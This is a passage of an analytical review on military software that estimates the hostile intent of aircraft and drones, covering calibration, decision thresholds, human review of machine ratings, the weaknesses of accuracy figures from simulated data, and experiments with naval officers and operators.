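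A single outcome can't refute a probability other than 0 or 100 percent. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of how national security officials judge uncertainty, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. Similarly, if the aircraft rated at 79 percent turns out to be an airliner, the rating may still have been right, since about one in five aircraft with that rating should be harmless. But the outcome is some evidence against the rating, because a harmless aircraft is about four and a half times as likely if the right figure was 7 percent as if it was 79. An officer who already doubted the software therefore has reason to doubt it more.

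Many cases together can settle the question, and standard sampling theory gives the number. Suppose the software rates *n* aircraft at 90 percent. If the rating is right, the share that turn out hostile will vary around 0.9 by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*). About 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors. To test the rating to within 5 percentage points, set 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

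*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If a calibrated system gives 138 cases a rating of 90 percent, it should be right in about 124 of them, and a count below 117 or above 131 would be a reason to doubt its calibration. These cases test only the 90 percent rating. Testing a rating of 79 percent with the same precision takes about 255 cases, because outcomes vary more when the probability is closer to one half. The cases must also be independent, so thirty aircraft in one raid count as far fewer than thirty cases.

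Off the quiet coast, 124 hostile aircraft would turn up among roughly 124,000 tracks, assuming the software rates every one of those aircraft at exactly 90 percent. Such tests are demanding even in hospitals, where data is plentiful because alarms sound all day and staff can usually find out what caused them. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), certifying software to an error budget of 5 percent took between 500 and 4,000 labelled events, depending on the set-up. For a budget of 1 percent, 8,000 events were not enough in any set-up.

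War produces few resolved cases, partly because attacks are rare. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* adds that practitioners seldom state explicit probabilities and that the most important judgements are often secret. Crews under attack also have little time to record what became of each track. If the ship shoots down an aircraft, it may never be known whether the pilot would have attacked, because wreckage can show that the aircraft carried missiles but not whether the pilot was going to launch them. If the ship sends a radio warning and the aircraft turns away, the pilot may have been an attacker who lost nerve or a civilian who was off course.

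These gaps are systematic. If crews fire on every aircraft that scores above 90 percent, nobody can establish afterwards what the highest-scoring aircraft intended, and the clear outcomes come mostly from low-scoring aircraft, where they matter little. Once adversaries learn that silence counts heavily, they can also send a false code, and the likelihood ratio that took years to measure no longer describes their behaviour.

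### From a probability to an order

Even a perfectly calibrated probability needs a decision threshold, which follows from the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Firing is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Holding fire is a mistake if it is hostile, so the expected cost of holding is *p* × the cost of a miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

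*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9/10, or 90 percent, and the officer should hold fire at 79 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the officer should fire. Each mistake is measured by how much worse its outcome is than that of the right choice in the same situation. If the ship's missile would probably fail to stop an attack anyway, a miss is less bad, so the threshold goes up.

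Medicine has used this formula for decades. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it for physicians deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Their version, 1/(1 + benefit/harm), gives the same answers. Benefit here means the benefit of treating a sick patient, and harm means the harm of treating a healthy one. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, doctors may treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

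The lowest probability at which someone is willing to act also implies how bad they consider each kind of error. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that being willing to treat at a probability of 5 percent amounts to regarding an untreated disease as 19 times worse than a needless treatment. By the same reasoning, a commander who is willing to fire at 79 percent, but no lower, regards a false alarm as about 3.8 times as bad as a miss, even if the commander has never made that comparison.

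No sensor can measure that ratio. Suppose that shooting down an airliner would kill 180 people and that failing to stop an attack would kill 20 of the ship's crew. If every life counts equally, the threshold for firing is 180/200, or 90 percent. A commander who gives the crew's lives twice the weight has a threshold of 82 percent, and so holds fire when the probability of an attack is 79 percent. One who gives them three times the weight has a threshold of 75 percent and fires. The two commanders give opposite orders even though they agree about the evidence and the probability. If the software's designers set the threshold in advance, they choose the weighting instead of the commander.

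The threshold also determines how much evidence an order needs. Reaching 90 percent takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171 if the base rate is 1 in 20, and 8,991 if it is 1 in 1,000. The silence and the closing course together give a ratio of 72, which is too low in either case.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula assumes that no further information is available, so it applies to the last moment when the ship can still fire. Before that, waiting thirty seconds or calling the pilot may be better than either choice, even when the probability is above the threshold.

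### Prediction and judgement

The formula has a probability on one side and how bad each outcome would be on the other. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide the work between machines and people in a similar way. They define prediction as filling in missing information and judgement as specifying what each outcome is worth. They argue that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, human judgement becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, because somebody has to decide what each new prediction is for.

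They don't expect this to hold for every task. Machines do best where data are plentiful and goals are well defined, as in logistics. Automation is risky where data are sparse but the goal is fixed, and they give a targeting error as an example. They expect people and machines to work together where data are plentiful but the judgement is hard, as in intelligence work. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgement is hard. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war.

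Intent estimation can fall into more than one of these categories. Data on harmless traffic are plentiful, but data on attackers are sparse. The task falls under risky automation if a navy fixes the threshold at 90 percent in advance, and under command if it leaves the threshold to the commander, even with the same software and data.

The division is also less clean than the formula suggests, because the prediction can already reflect payoffs. A drone classifier trained with Kaza and colleagues' unequal penalties for mistakes leans towards "attack". A commander who then lowers the threshold because missed attacks are harmful has counted that harm twice. A threat rating that includes the reach of an aircraft's weapons creates the same problem. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a medical equivalent. When doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, that outcome enters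 the original threshold model twice, in the probability and in the payoffs.

The person on the ship cannot leave prediction to the machine either. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect front-line personnel to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable. By their definitions, this is part of prediction because it is a factual question about missing information. Johnson (2022) goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, arguing that the line between machines that analyse and humans who decide will become increasingly blurred. The argument rests on military theory rather than measurements, but the warship example is consistent with it, because an officer who doubts a 79 percent rating is usually doubting the prediction rather than reconsidering what an airliner is worth.

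A narrower claim still holds, that no amount of data can settle how bad each kind of error would be. This supports keeping a person in charge of the threshold, but it does not show that the same person can tell whether the probability is reliable.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Suppose the software is right more often than the officer, and any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. Review can then change the result only when they disagree. Overruling the software either corrects an error or introduces one, so the pair is more accurate than the software alone only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that under these assumptions this condition is necessary and sufficient for the pair to be more accurate than either member.

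They then checked it against seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and decided again. The combination beat both the clinicians and the software in three studies, and in all three the clinicians had initially been slightly more accurate than the software. In the other four, the software was better, and overrides were wrong more often than right.

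Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that strong software can erode people's willingness to correct it. But by their own counts, radiologists in the study of knee scans seem to have given the software little weight, whether it was right or wrong. They kept their answers in 202 of the 223 cases where they had been right and the software wrong, and in 238 of the 284 cases where they had been wrong and the software right. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) were also less accurate than the software helping them, reaching 76 percent with a lie detector that was right 90 percent of the time.

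Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whereas the threshold formula weights mistakes by how bad they are. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, an officer's decisions to stop the ship from firing are worthwhile as long as more than one in ten is right. A reviewer can therefore lower the system's accuracy and still save lives, provided that the errors shift from false alarms towards misses.

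To raise accuracy, an officer needs to know something that the software doesn't, such as independent evidence about the aircraft. Suppose its pilot answers a radio call in a way that is twenty times more common among harmless aircraft than hostile ones. If the software has no access to the radio, the officer can divide the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 20, which lowers the probability from 79 percent to 16 percent.

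If the officer only looks again at the silence and the closing course, there is no new evidence, and the correct figure is still 79 percent. Officers may well feel surer after looking, but one who treated the second look as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 72 again and arrive at 99.6 percent. Agreement between two people who read the same display adds no evidence either, because it shows only that both read the display correctly.

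This makes it less obvious that software should have all the available data. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the agency gave its algorithm the family's history but no explicit information about the current concern, which only the caseworkers saw. The study suggests that this may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other. Hammond expects a naval decision aid to work from the same information as the warfare officer, which would leave the officer with no separate evidence. To preserve some, a navy could withhold radio replies from the software, but the software's estimates would then be worse whenever the officer was too busy to listen.

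The other useful kind of knowledge is about when the software fails. An officer who has learned that it tends to swap two aircraft's IFF replies when their tracks cross can discount the rating in those cases and trust it in others. Knowing only how good the software is in general is not enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that even if every adviser is calibrated, any rule for combining their answers that is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate adviser must essentially always follow the same one, except when another is completely certain. Doing better requires information about how the advisers' errors are related. The software can supply some of this information. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people gained more from systems whose confidence was a better guide to when they were right, although all the systems were equally accurate.

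*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether people's predictions still carry information about outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. On the ship, this would test whether officers know anything beyond what the software records. Among tracks with identical recorded data, it would check whether the ones that worried the officers were hostile more often. The test requires cases whose outcomes are known, and the shortage of these that limits calibration would limit this test too.

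Douer and Meyer's *Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to measure the human share of responsibility for an outcome, which is roughly how much of the uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's part is known. If an officer always accepts the recommendation, anyone who sees the display can predict the order, and the officer's share is zero. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people formally perform major functions, and conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of both the person and the machine, and it leaves out time pressure. High influence also doesn't imply accuracy, since an officer who overruled the software at random would have plenty of influence on the result and make it worse.

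### Errors that look like any other output

Machine learning changes which errors a reviewer has to catch. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that machine learning systems learn statistical plausibility, not causes, so they make different mistakes from people, including some that look absurd to a person. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program ranks a site as a probable target because it resembles hostile sites in earlier wars, although the site has since become a civilian logistics centre. An operator who knows the area could catch this error. They conclude that a person able to verify the results independently must do so.

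The difference in errors helps review, because people can correct only mistakes they don't share. But reviewers must also be able to recognise the mistake. Anyone can see that a photograph labelled "tank" shows a bus, but a wrong "79 percent hostile" looks the same as a right one, and there is no picture of the pilot's intentions to compare it with. In the logistics example, the operator succeeds because he or she has recent local knowledge, which is independent information of the kind already described.

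Some of the paper's claims are too strong. Its example of how errors accumulate is a program that gets about 95 percent of image patches right, applied to an object that needs 30 patches. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent, if errors on different patches are independent. The same assumption failed for the silent aircraft. If bad lighting spoils all 30 patches or none, the chance is 5 percent. The paper also states that an AI system will report any result with optimistic confidence, although it lists methods for calibrating confidence a few pages earlier. Those methods break down when conditions change, which is probably a better objection, but it applies equally to a hand-built Bayesian network with the wrong base rate.

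Stadelmann and colleagues expect human oversight to help when operators can evaluate an output independently and have time to do so. They expect it to do harm when workload or pressure reduces it to rubber-stamping, when deliberation causes delay, or when people override correct outputs. They recommend concentrating on anomalies and irreversible decisions because people can't review everything. An order to fire is irreversible, so it would qualify for review, but an officer with three minutes and no separate source of information still wouldn't meet their conditions for oversight to help.

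### Checking the record

A defender of the software can reply that people are no better. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, when security officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Nobody has 138 resolved cases to check the officer on watch either, and an officer acting on a hunch doesn't give a base rate that someone else could correct. Demanding a proven record only from the software would favour the officer, who has been tested less.

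The reply suggests that it is better to check the software's percentages later, outside the operations room, though it doesn't make them right. Because the software produces an explicit number for every track, a navy can store the tracks, find out months later from flight records what most of the aircraft were, and run the same version again with a different base rate or with one cue removed. It can't rerun an officer's judgement in this way. The people checking would also have time and information that nobody has in an operations room.

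The figure of 138 applies to a precise test, and large errors would show up after fewer cases. Suppose the software still uses a base rate of 1 hostile track in 20 after the ship has moved to the quiet coast. Of the next ten aircraft that it rates at 79 percent, usually no more than one will be hostile. If the rating were correct, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 100,000. Ten resolved cases would be enough to expose a mistake that an officer could not have found in any one of them, and the base rate could then be corrected for every later track.

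Such a check works best on false alarms. Peacetime traffic includes thousands of harmless aircraft, and it is easy to count how many of them receive high scores. Because it includes few or no attackers, it provides almost no evidence about misses. Exercises can add simulated attackers whose intent the organisers know, but these fly as the organisers expect an enemy to fly. A software update or a change in the enemy's tactics also makes part of the old record obsolete, and the navy may not learn of the new tactics until after an attack.

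## Tests of intent-recognition software on simulated data

Because peacetime records contain almost no attacks, researchers usually simulate the ones they use to train intent-recognition software. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) explain in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* that security concerns make most combat data unavailable, and that staging air combat to collect more is impractical. A simulator can generate thousands of attacks, repeat one with half the radar reports missing, and record the purpose of each flight, which investigators can rarely establish after a real one. The alternatives are not obviously better. For example, *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes* (2026) uses clips from films and television, where cockpit scenes and dialogue help to show what a pilot means to do.

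The reported accuracies are high. *A BiLSTM+Attention Method for Predicting the Intentions of Air Combat Targets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.56 percent for combat between two pairs of aircraft. *Implementation Technique and Validation of Target Intention Recognition Under Interference* (Shi, 2026) reports 91.8 percent for an air defence simulation with heavy electronic interference, with the software answering within 0.7 seconds. How informative these percentages are depends mostly on who decided the right answers and how closely the test cases resembled the training cases.

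### How a neural network reads a track

Experts can fill in the probability tables of a Bayesian network by hand, whereas a neural network learns its parameters from labelled examples. The network in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes in nine measurements of each aircraft at 12 successive moments. The measurements are speed, acceleration, height, distance, heading, bearing, the strength of the radar echo, whether the aircraft's radar is on, and whether something is jamming it. The network produces a score for each of six labels: attack, retreat, electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance and feint (a mock attack intended to deceive).

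During training, a program compares the network's scores for each example with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights, about 39,000 numbers in this case, to raise that label's score. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labels in the data, including any that exist only because of the simulator's design. Nobody gives it rules, such as that a fast, low approach suggests an attack.

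Many of these networks are recurrent, which means that they process the rows in order and carry forward a running summary, itself a list of numbers. Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, use a common design called a gated recurrent unit. At each row, it calculates a candidate summary and blends it with the old one:

new summary = (1 − *z*) × old summary + *z* × candidate

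The network calculates *z*, a number between 0 and 1, from the current row and the old summary. If *z* is 0.1, the network keeps 90 percent of the old summary, which might suit a brief wobble in height. If *z* is 0.9, the candidate replaces most of the old summary, which might suit the moment when an aircraft switches on its fire-control radar. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly, with three such gates. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) also processes the rows from last to first, so later rows can affect how the network interprets an early turn.

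Attention is a further calculation that weights each row, so a few informative seconds can count for more than a long stretch of level flight. Niu and colleagues also weight the columns. Shi's software is a Transformer, which relies mainly on attention instead of a running summary.

### Scores that add up to 100 percent

The last step in most of these networks is a formula called softmax, which turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here are three invented sets of scores for a network with three labels:

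| Raw scores | Attack | Surveillance | Feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| −8, −9, −10 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Doubling all of a network's raw scores never changes which label ranks highest. Two networks that differed only in this way would have the same accuracy, but one could put the chance of an attack at 66.5 percent while the other put it at 86.7. They can't both be calibrated, and their accuracy wouldn't show which was wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that softmax percentages need not match the true probabilities and are often overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number, which engineers choose using labelled cases kept out of training.

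The scores −8, −9 and −10 are each ten lower than 2, 1 and 0, but softmax converts both sets to the same percentages because it depends only on the differences between scores. The percentages therefore cannot indicate that none of the labels fits. Given an airliner, Niu and colleagues' network would still produce six percentages adding up to 100, even though none of its six labels describes an airliner.

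Researchers can test calibration when outcomes are easy to see. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) presents models that predict whether a driver is about to change lanes, which can be checked within seconds. The models had calibration errors below 10 percent even before correction. The studies of aircraft, drones and ground vehicles compared below measure accuracy but not calibration.

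### Who decides the right answer

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network's top label matches the "true" one, which someone has to assign. Niu and colleagues use labels that represent the experience of decision-makers. Their network matched those labels in 98.25 percent of 3,200 test samples, compared with 86.31 percent for a plain LSTM. This shows that the network can reproduce the experts' classification. If the experts consistently misread a manoeuvre, a network that repeated their mistake would score higher than one that identified the intent correctly.

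*Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses labels supplied by experts. The data are 40 simulated scenarios, each following five military vehicles for an hour on a real road network. The new method scored 92.9 percent, against 91.5 percent for a Transformer. The test set has only six scenarios, and vehicles moving together for an hour provide far fewer independent cases than the number of recorded seconds suggests. The 1.4-point lead may therefore be due to chance.

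Ma and colleagues also report "uncertainty", measured as entropy, and treat a low value as a good result. Entropy is low when a network assigns nearly all its probability to one label. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a network that is confidently wrong also gets a good value. Ambiguous labels make this problem worse. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies them as a separate source of calibration error, and expert opinions about intent are likely to be ambiguous fairly often.

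Bhutia and colleagues replaced the experts' case-by-case judgement with written rules. They generated 4,000 tracks, 500 for each of eight types of aircraft or missile, and divided each track into 20 one-second pieces. A piece counts as "attacking" if the target is approaching and pointing towards the aircraft that carries the software. An extra condition applies to targets behind that aircraft. An attacking fighter is "hostile", an attacking airliner is "suspicious", and a fighter that is not attacking is also "suspicious". An attacking military helicopter meets the written definitions of both "hostile" and "suspicious".

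The classifier's inputs are the share of each second in which each rule held and an estimate of the target's type. These inputs largely determine the correct answer, so the main remaining source of error is the type estimate. The full method and a simple decision tree with the same inputs were each right 93 percent of the time. Bhutia and colleagues argue that their method is still better because it assigns higher confidence to its correct answers. It gains that confidence by using belief functions to combine successive seconds of the same track, although those seconds are hardly independent evidence.

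Under these rules, "intent" means little more than an object's type and current direction. In one of the paper's examples, a missile changes from "hostile" to "suspicious" when it veers away. The label may be a useful warning for a pilot, but it does not show what anyone plans to do. If a fighter pilot is flying parallel for now but intends to attack in five minutes, "suspicious" is still the correct label under the rules.

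*A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) labels each simulated drone's intent according to the route it follows. Drones that fly S-shaped paths around farmland are labelled as spraying, ones that circle wind turbines as orbiting, and ones that follow power lines as inspecting them. All other drones are labelled "free flight", which covers both aimless flying and attacks on the electrical substation that the system protects, so the network trained on these labels does not learn to recognise an attack. A formula then ranks the free-flying drones by how close they will pass to the substation, how soon, and how high they are.

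Six networks, trained for observation periods of 5 to 30 seconds, had reported accuracies between 96 and 100 percent. The three that reached 100 percent had no free-flying drones in their data, so they never had to identify that group, which includes attackers. The other three accuracies correspond to 2 errors in 58 flights, 1 in 55 and 1 in 28. The size of the data set is unclear because the paper's text gives 3,000 flights, while its tables add up to 2,500 and 2,510.

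| Study | Cases | Source of the "true" intent | Accuracy | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 16,000 samples | Decision-makers' experience | 98.25% | 95.96% |
| Ma and colleagues | 40 scenarios | Expert annotators | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Bhutia and colleagues | 4,000 tracks | Rules about type and direction | 93% | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,500 to 3,000 flights | The simulated route | 96–100% | None tested |

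These percentages cannot rank the four methods, because each study has its own labels, inputs and data.

### Flights from an unfamiliar program

In all four studies, the training and test cases come from the same collection. If one program generates a thousand attacks with small variations and a researcher sets aside two hundred for testing, each test attack closely resembles some of the training attacks. *A novel air target intention recognition method* states that deep learning methods for this task assume that training and test data follow the same distribution, and that accuracy can fall when they do not.

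The data can also differ from the real world in ways that such tests would not reveal. Bhutia and colleagues' simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second. The aircraft approaching the warship in the earlier example flies at 250 metres a second, an ordinary speed for an airliner. In their data, only fighters, missiles and the fastest military helicopters reach that speed. If the software mistook an airliner at that speed for a fighter, and the airliner was heading straight towards the aircraft carrying the software, the rules would classify it as "hostile".

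*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers wrote 22 programs that fly simulated drones with five intents: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike and escape. Each program flew 15 combinations of drone and payload in each of three settings, for a total of 990 flights. Each flight's label is the objective of its program, so the true intent is known exactly. For testing, the researchers held back one program per intent, so the networks had to recognise, for example, a strike that followed a pattern absent from their training data. They repeated this with three different selections of programs.

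Their own system feeds the radar track and a camera image into a small language model that can process pictures. It was right in 71.6 percent of cases, compared with 67.9 percent for the best network that used only the track and 20 percent for guessing. An adapted version of Niu and colleagues' network managed 49.8 percent, about half its original figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the adapted network had six measurements instead of nine and trained on 576 flights instead of 12,800 samples. But the result does show that the original 98.25 percent is a poor guide to performance on other data.

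Accuracy also varied greatly between intents. The system recognised 94 percent of strikes but only 24 percent of probes, in which a drone tests a boundary without committing to an attack. The best track-only network recognised 3 percent of probes. The system's overall accuracy of 71.6 percent does not show how poorly it recognises probes, which matters because a commander deciding whether to fire needs to tell a probe from an attack.

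Most of the test used complete flights. A strike is easiest to recognise at the end, when the drone converges on its target, but recognising it that late is least useful to a defender. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested shorter tracks. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 70 percent across the five intents for complete tracks, 59 percent for the first half and 44 percent for the first quarter.

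The design of the simulated data makes payload useless as evidence of intent. Every program flew with every payload, so a drone carrying a missile is no more likely to be on a strike than one carrying nothing. In Bayes' rule, the payload has a likelihood ratio of 1. This makes the test of flight behaviour stricter, because a network can't identify strikes by detecting bombs. But training on these flights also gives a network no basis for treating a visible bomb as a warning.

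### Noise, feints and disguise

Several studies deliberately degrade their data. The accuracy of Niu and colleagues' software falls from 98 to 73 percent when half the data are missing, and to 46 percent when 70 percent are missing. Bhutia and colleagues add random errors to the measurements, and at the highest level of one kind of noise their software's accuracy drops from 93 to 75 percent. Shi's software is 91.8 percent accurate under simulated electronic interference. These tests are useful because real sensors fail, but random errors affect crucial and unimportant moments alike, whereas an adversary would try to hide the crucial ones.

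Niu and colleagues include feints in their simulated data, and their network recognises 98 percent of them. That figure is suspiciously high, because a feint succeeds by looking like an attack. If a network can separate the two almost perfectly, the feints in the data must differ from the attacks in some measurement that the network receives. Real crews who knew which measurement it was would try to remove the difference.

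Disguising an attack as something harmless may be easier. In Wang and colleagues' system, only drones labelled "free flight" go on to the threat ranking. If an attacker first flew a few S-shaped passes over the farmland, the system could label the drone "spraying" and leave it out of the ranking. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model deception, which is common in combat.

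Retraining the software on past deceptions would help, but the adversary can adapt too. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated an agent travelling across simple grids and found that it could keep hiding its destination from a neural network that learned from every previous trip. The network received the true destination after each trip, information a navy could not expect to get every time.

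There are limits to how well an attacker can disguise its intent. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) points out that a physical vehicle, unlike a false signal in a computer network, has to spend energy on every deceptive move and can only turn and accelerate so fast. An attacker also has to come within weapons range eventually, and software that recognises the final approach will detect it then. But the warship's crew had less than three minutes from first detection, so a disguise that lasted two minutes could be enough.

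### The share of attacks in the test

Attacks make up 16 percent of Niu and colleagues' test samples and 20 percent of Chen and colleagues' test flights. Researchers have good reason to include so many, because a network can't learn much from a few examples. But in the earlier example of a quiet coast, only 1 track in 1,000 was hostile.

Niu and colleagues' network found 501 of the 512 attacks in their test and wrongly labelled 12 of the other 2,688 samples as attacks, a false alarm rate of about 0.45 percent. If its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same off the quiet coast, the network would flag 98 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 tracks, along with about 446 of the 99,900 other tracks. Only 18 percent of its "attack" labels would be correct, compared with 98 percent in the test.

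The false alarm rate would be different for civil traffic such as airliners and fishing helicopters, because the other samples in the test were military activities such as feints and reconnaissance. Civil traffic might be easier to tell from an attack, or the network might misclassify it because it was not trained on any. A navy could measure the real rate on recorded civil flights, but it would still need simulated attacks to estimate how many real attacks the network would miss. A team that had no part in building the training data could write the simulated attacks, with instructions to make them hard for the software to detect.

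## Experiments and surveys with officers and operators

Simulated tracks can be used to measure how often software is wrong, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether a crew makes better decisions with it than without it. It helps to know first how officers judge intent without it.

### How officers judge intent unaided

Liebhaber and Feher, whose research produced the 18 cues described earlier, also studied how naval air defence staff use them. Their participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. They typically consulted only 6 to 13 of the cues for any one aircraft. They first guessed what kind of aircraft it was, and the guess gave them a template: the cues worth checking, the values to expect for each, and a starting threat rating. For an airliner, an officer would expect a high altitude and a course along an air lane. Participants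 then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order, starting with those they gave the most weight, and raised or lowered the rating.

The researchers found no evidence that participants switched to another template when data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, participants attributed the mismatch to an outside cause or a plausible intention on the pilot's part. For example, an officer on the warship who had decided that the approaching aircraft was an airliner might blame its silence on a broken IFF set.

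Explaining away a mismatch isn't always a mistake, because a broken radio does explain silence. Participants also took conflicting data into account, and one unexpected value among the six most heavily weighted cues was likely to change their threat rating. A broken radio, an early descent and a detour around bad weather are each believable, but an aircraft whose behaviour needs all three explanations is much less likely to be an airliner than one whose behaviour needs only one. Participants could easily miss this because they seemed to respond to particular cues rather than to the overall pattern. Software could track the whole pattern for them.

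Liebhaber and Feher turned their findings into an algorithm and compared its threat ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The p-value they report, 0.022, is what a correlation of that size would give over about ten pairs of ratings. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. Like the tests of neural networks against experts' labels, the comparison measures how closely the algorithm agrees with people's judgements, not how accurate its ratings are.

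### The TADMUS decision aid

The US Navy had begun to study these habits after the Vincennes and Stark incidents, in a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype decision aid meant to support the way officers already think. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed the design to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who direct the fight from the operations room. The officers had served an average of 18 years.

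One of the aid's seven windows, called SABER, dealt directly with intent. For a selected aircraft it showed three hypotheses side by side: attack, harassment and an aircraft in distress. Under each hypothesis it listed the supporting evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it. On the sample screen, the evidence for an attack included take-off from a hostile site and no response to warnings. But the aircraft's fire-control radar was off, so an officer who accepted the attack hypothesis had to assume that the radar had failed. To accept the distress hypothesis, an officer had to assume that the IFF set, the communications and the navigation equipment had all failed. Putting these assumptions in one list helps officers notice how many they are making to explain away conflicting evidence.

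The window came in two versions. One listed all the supporting evidence, and the other left out anything that appeared under all three hypotheses, such as "descending". Leaving it out makes sense if the evidence is equally probable under each hypothesis, but nine of the eleven officers who stated a preference wanted the full list. Some felt that the system should not withhold information. One pointed out that an attacker accelerates differently from an aircraft in distress, so the same word can appear under every hypothesis and still help to tell the hypotheses apart.

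The officers had more basic objections too. Several cared far more about an aircraft's identity than its intent, because their rules of engagement depended on identity. Two said they would never trust a machine to determine it. Others doubted that anyone could tell an attack from harassment by watching how an aircraft flew. One argued that a pilot sent to harass a ship would try to look dangerous, while a real attacker would look harmless for as long as possible. That officer thought the best evidence was the weapons on board, intercepted communications and intelligence reports. Another said that officers would not need the window in situations where they had enough time to use it.

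Two remarks raise doubts about whether an officer could use such a display to check the system. A commanding officer who had tried a similar matrix for identifying aircraft said that "good guys could be shot" in training when users followed it blindly. Another said that captains and tactical action officers decide whether to accept an identification but do not work on the problem themselves. If that is typical, the people with authority to fire would seldom read the list of assumptions.

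Rummel collected opinions about a prototype and did not measure whether it improved decisions. Liebhaber and Feher later judged the TADMUS aid successful overall. They added that its approach to threat assessment had received very little investigation, and that experienced users considered its method of ranking threats too simple.

### Fourteen operators and a Bayesian network

BAE Systems measured the performance of 14 operators with and without its Bayesian network, which Bladon and colleagues described in 2006. With the aid, the operators responded to threats 14 percent faster and classified an average of 31.4 tracks instead of 26.9, an increase of about 17 percent. They were slightly slower to decide correctly whose side an aircraft was on. Eleven of the 14 preferred the aid. If the operators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time.

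A 14 percent gain is modest, but it could matter to a crew with three minutes to assess thirty tracks. The slower allegiance decisions are harder to interpret. Operators may have taken longer because they were comparing the network's answer with their own, as a reviewer should, or simply because they had more to read.

Operators in the trial also improved with practice. When each person does the task twice, practice improves the second attempt, whichever display it uses. This effect cancels out only if equal numbers start with and without the aid. Even then, with 14 people, differences in how fast individuals learn can distort the result.

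A more recent experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) asked 25 students, most of them in military training, to protect a simulated convoy using information from several large screens. An aid tracked each participant's gaze and, if they missed an important change for three seconds, alerted them with a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. The aid did not estimate intent. Participants did half of the test with the aid and half without it, in an order that varied between them.

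Participants scored higher with the aid overall, but the gain was clear only among those who had done the unaided run first. Those who started with the aid scored about the same on both runs. Practice could explain this difference. If the aid adds *A* points and a practice run adds *P*, people who use the aid second score *A* + *P* higher with it, and people who use it first score *A* − *P* higher. If *A* − *P* is close to zero, the aid helps about as much as one practice run. That is a real benefit, though an ordinary training session might provide it too.

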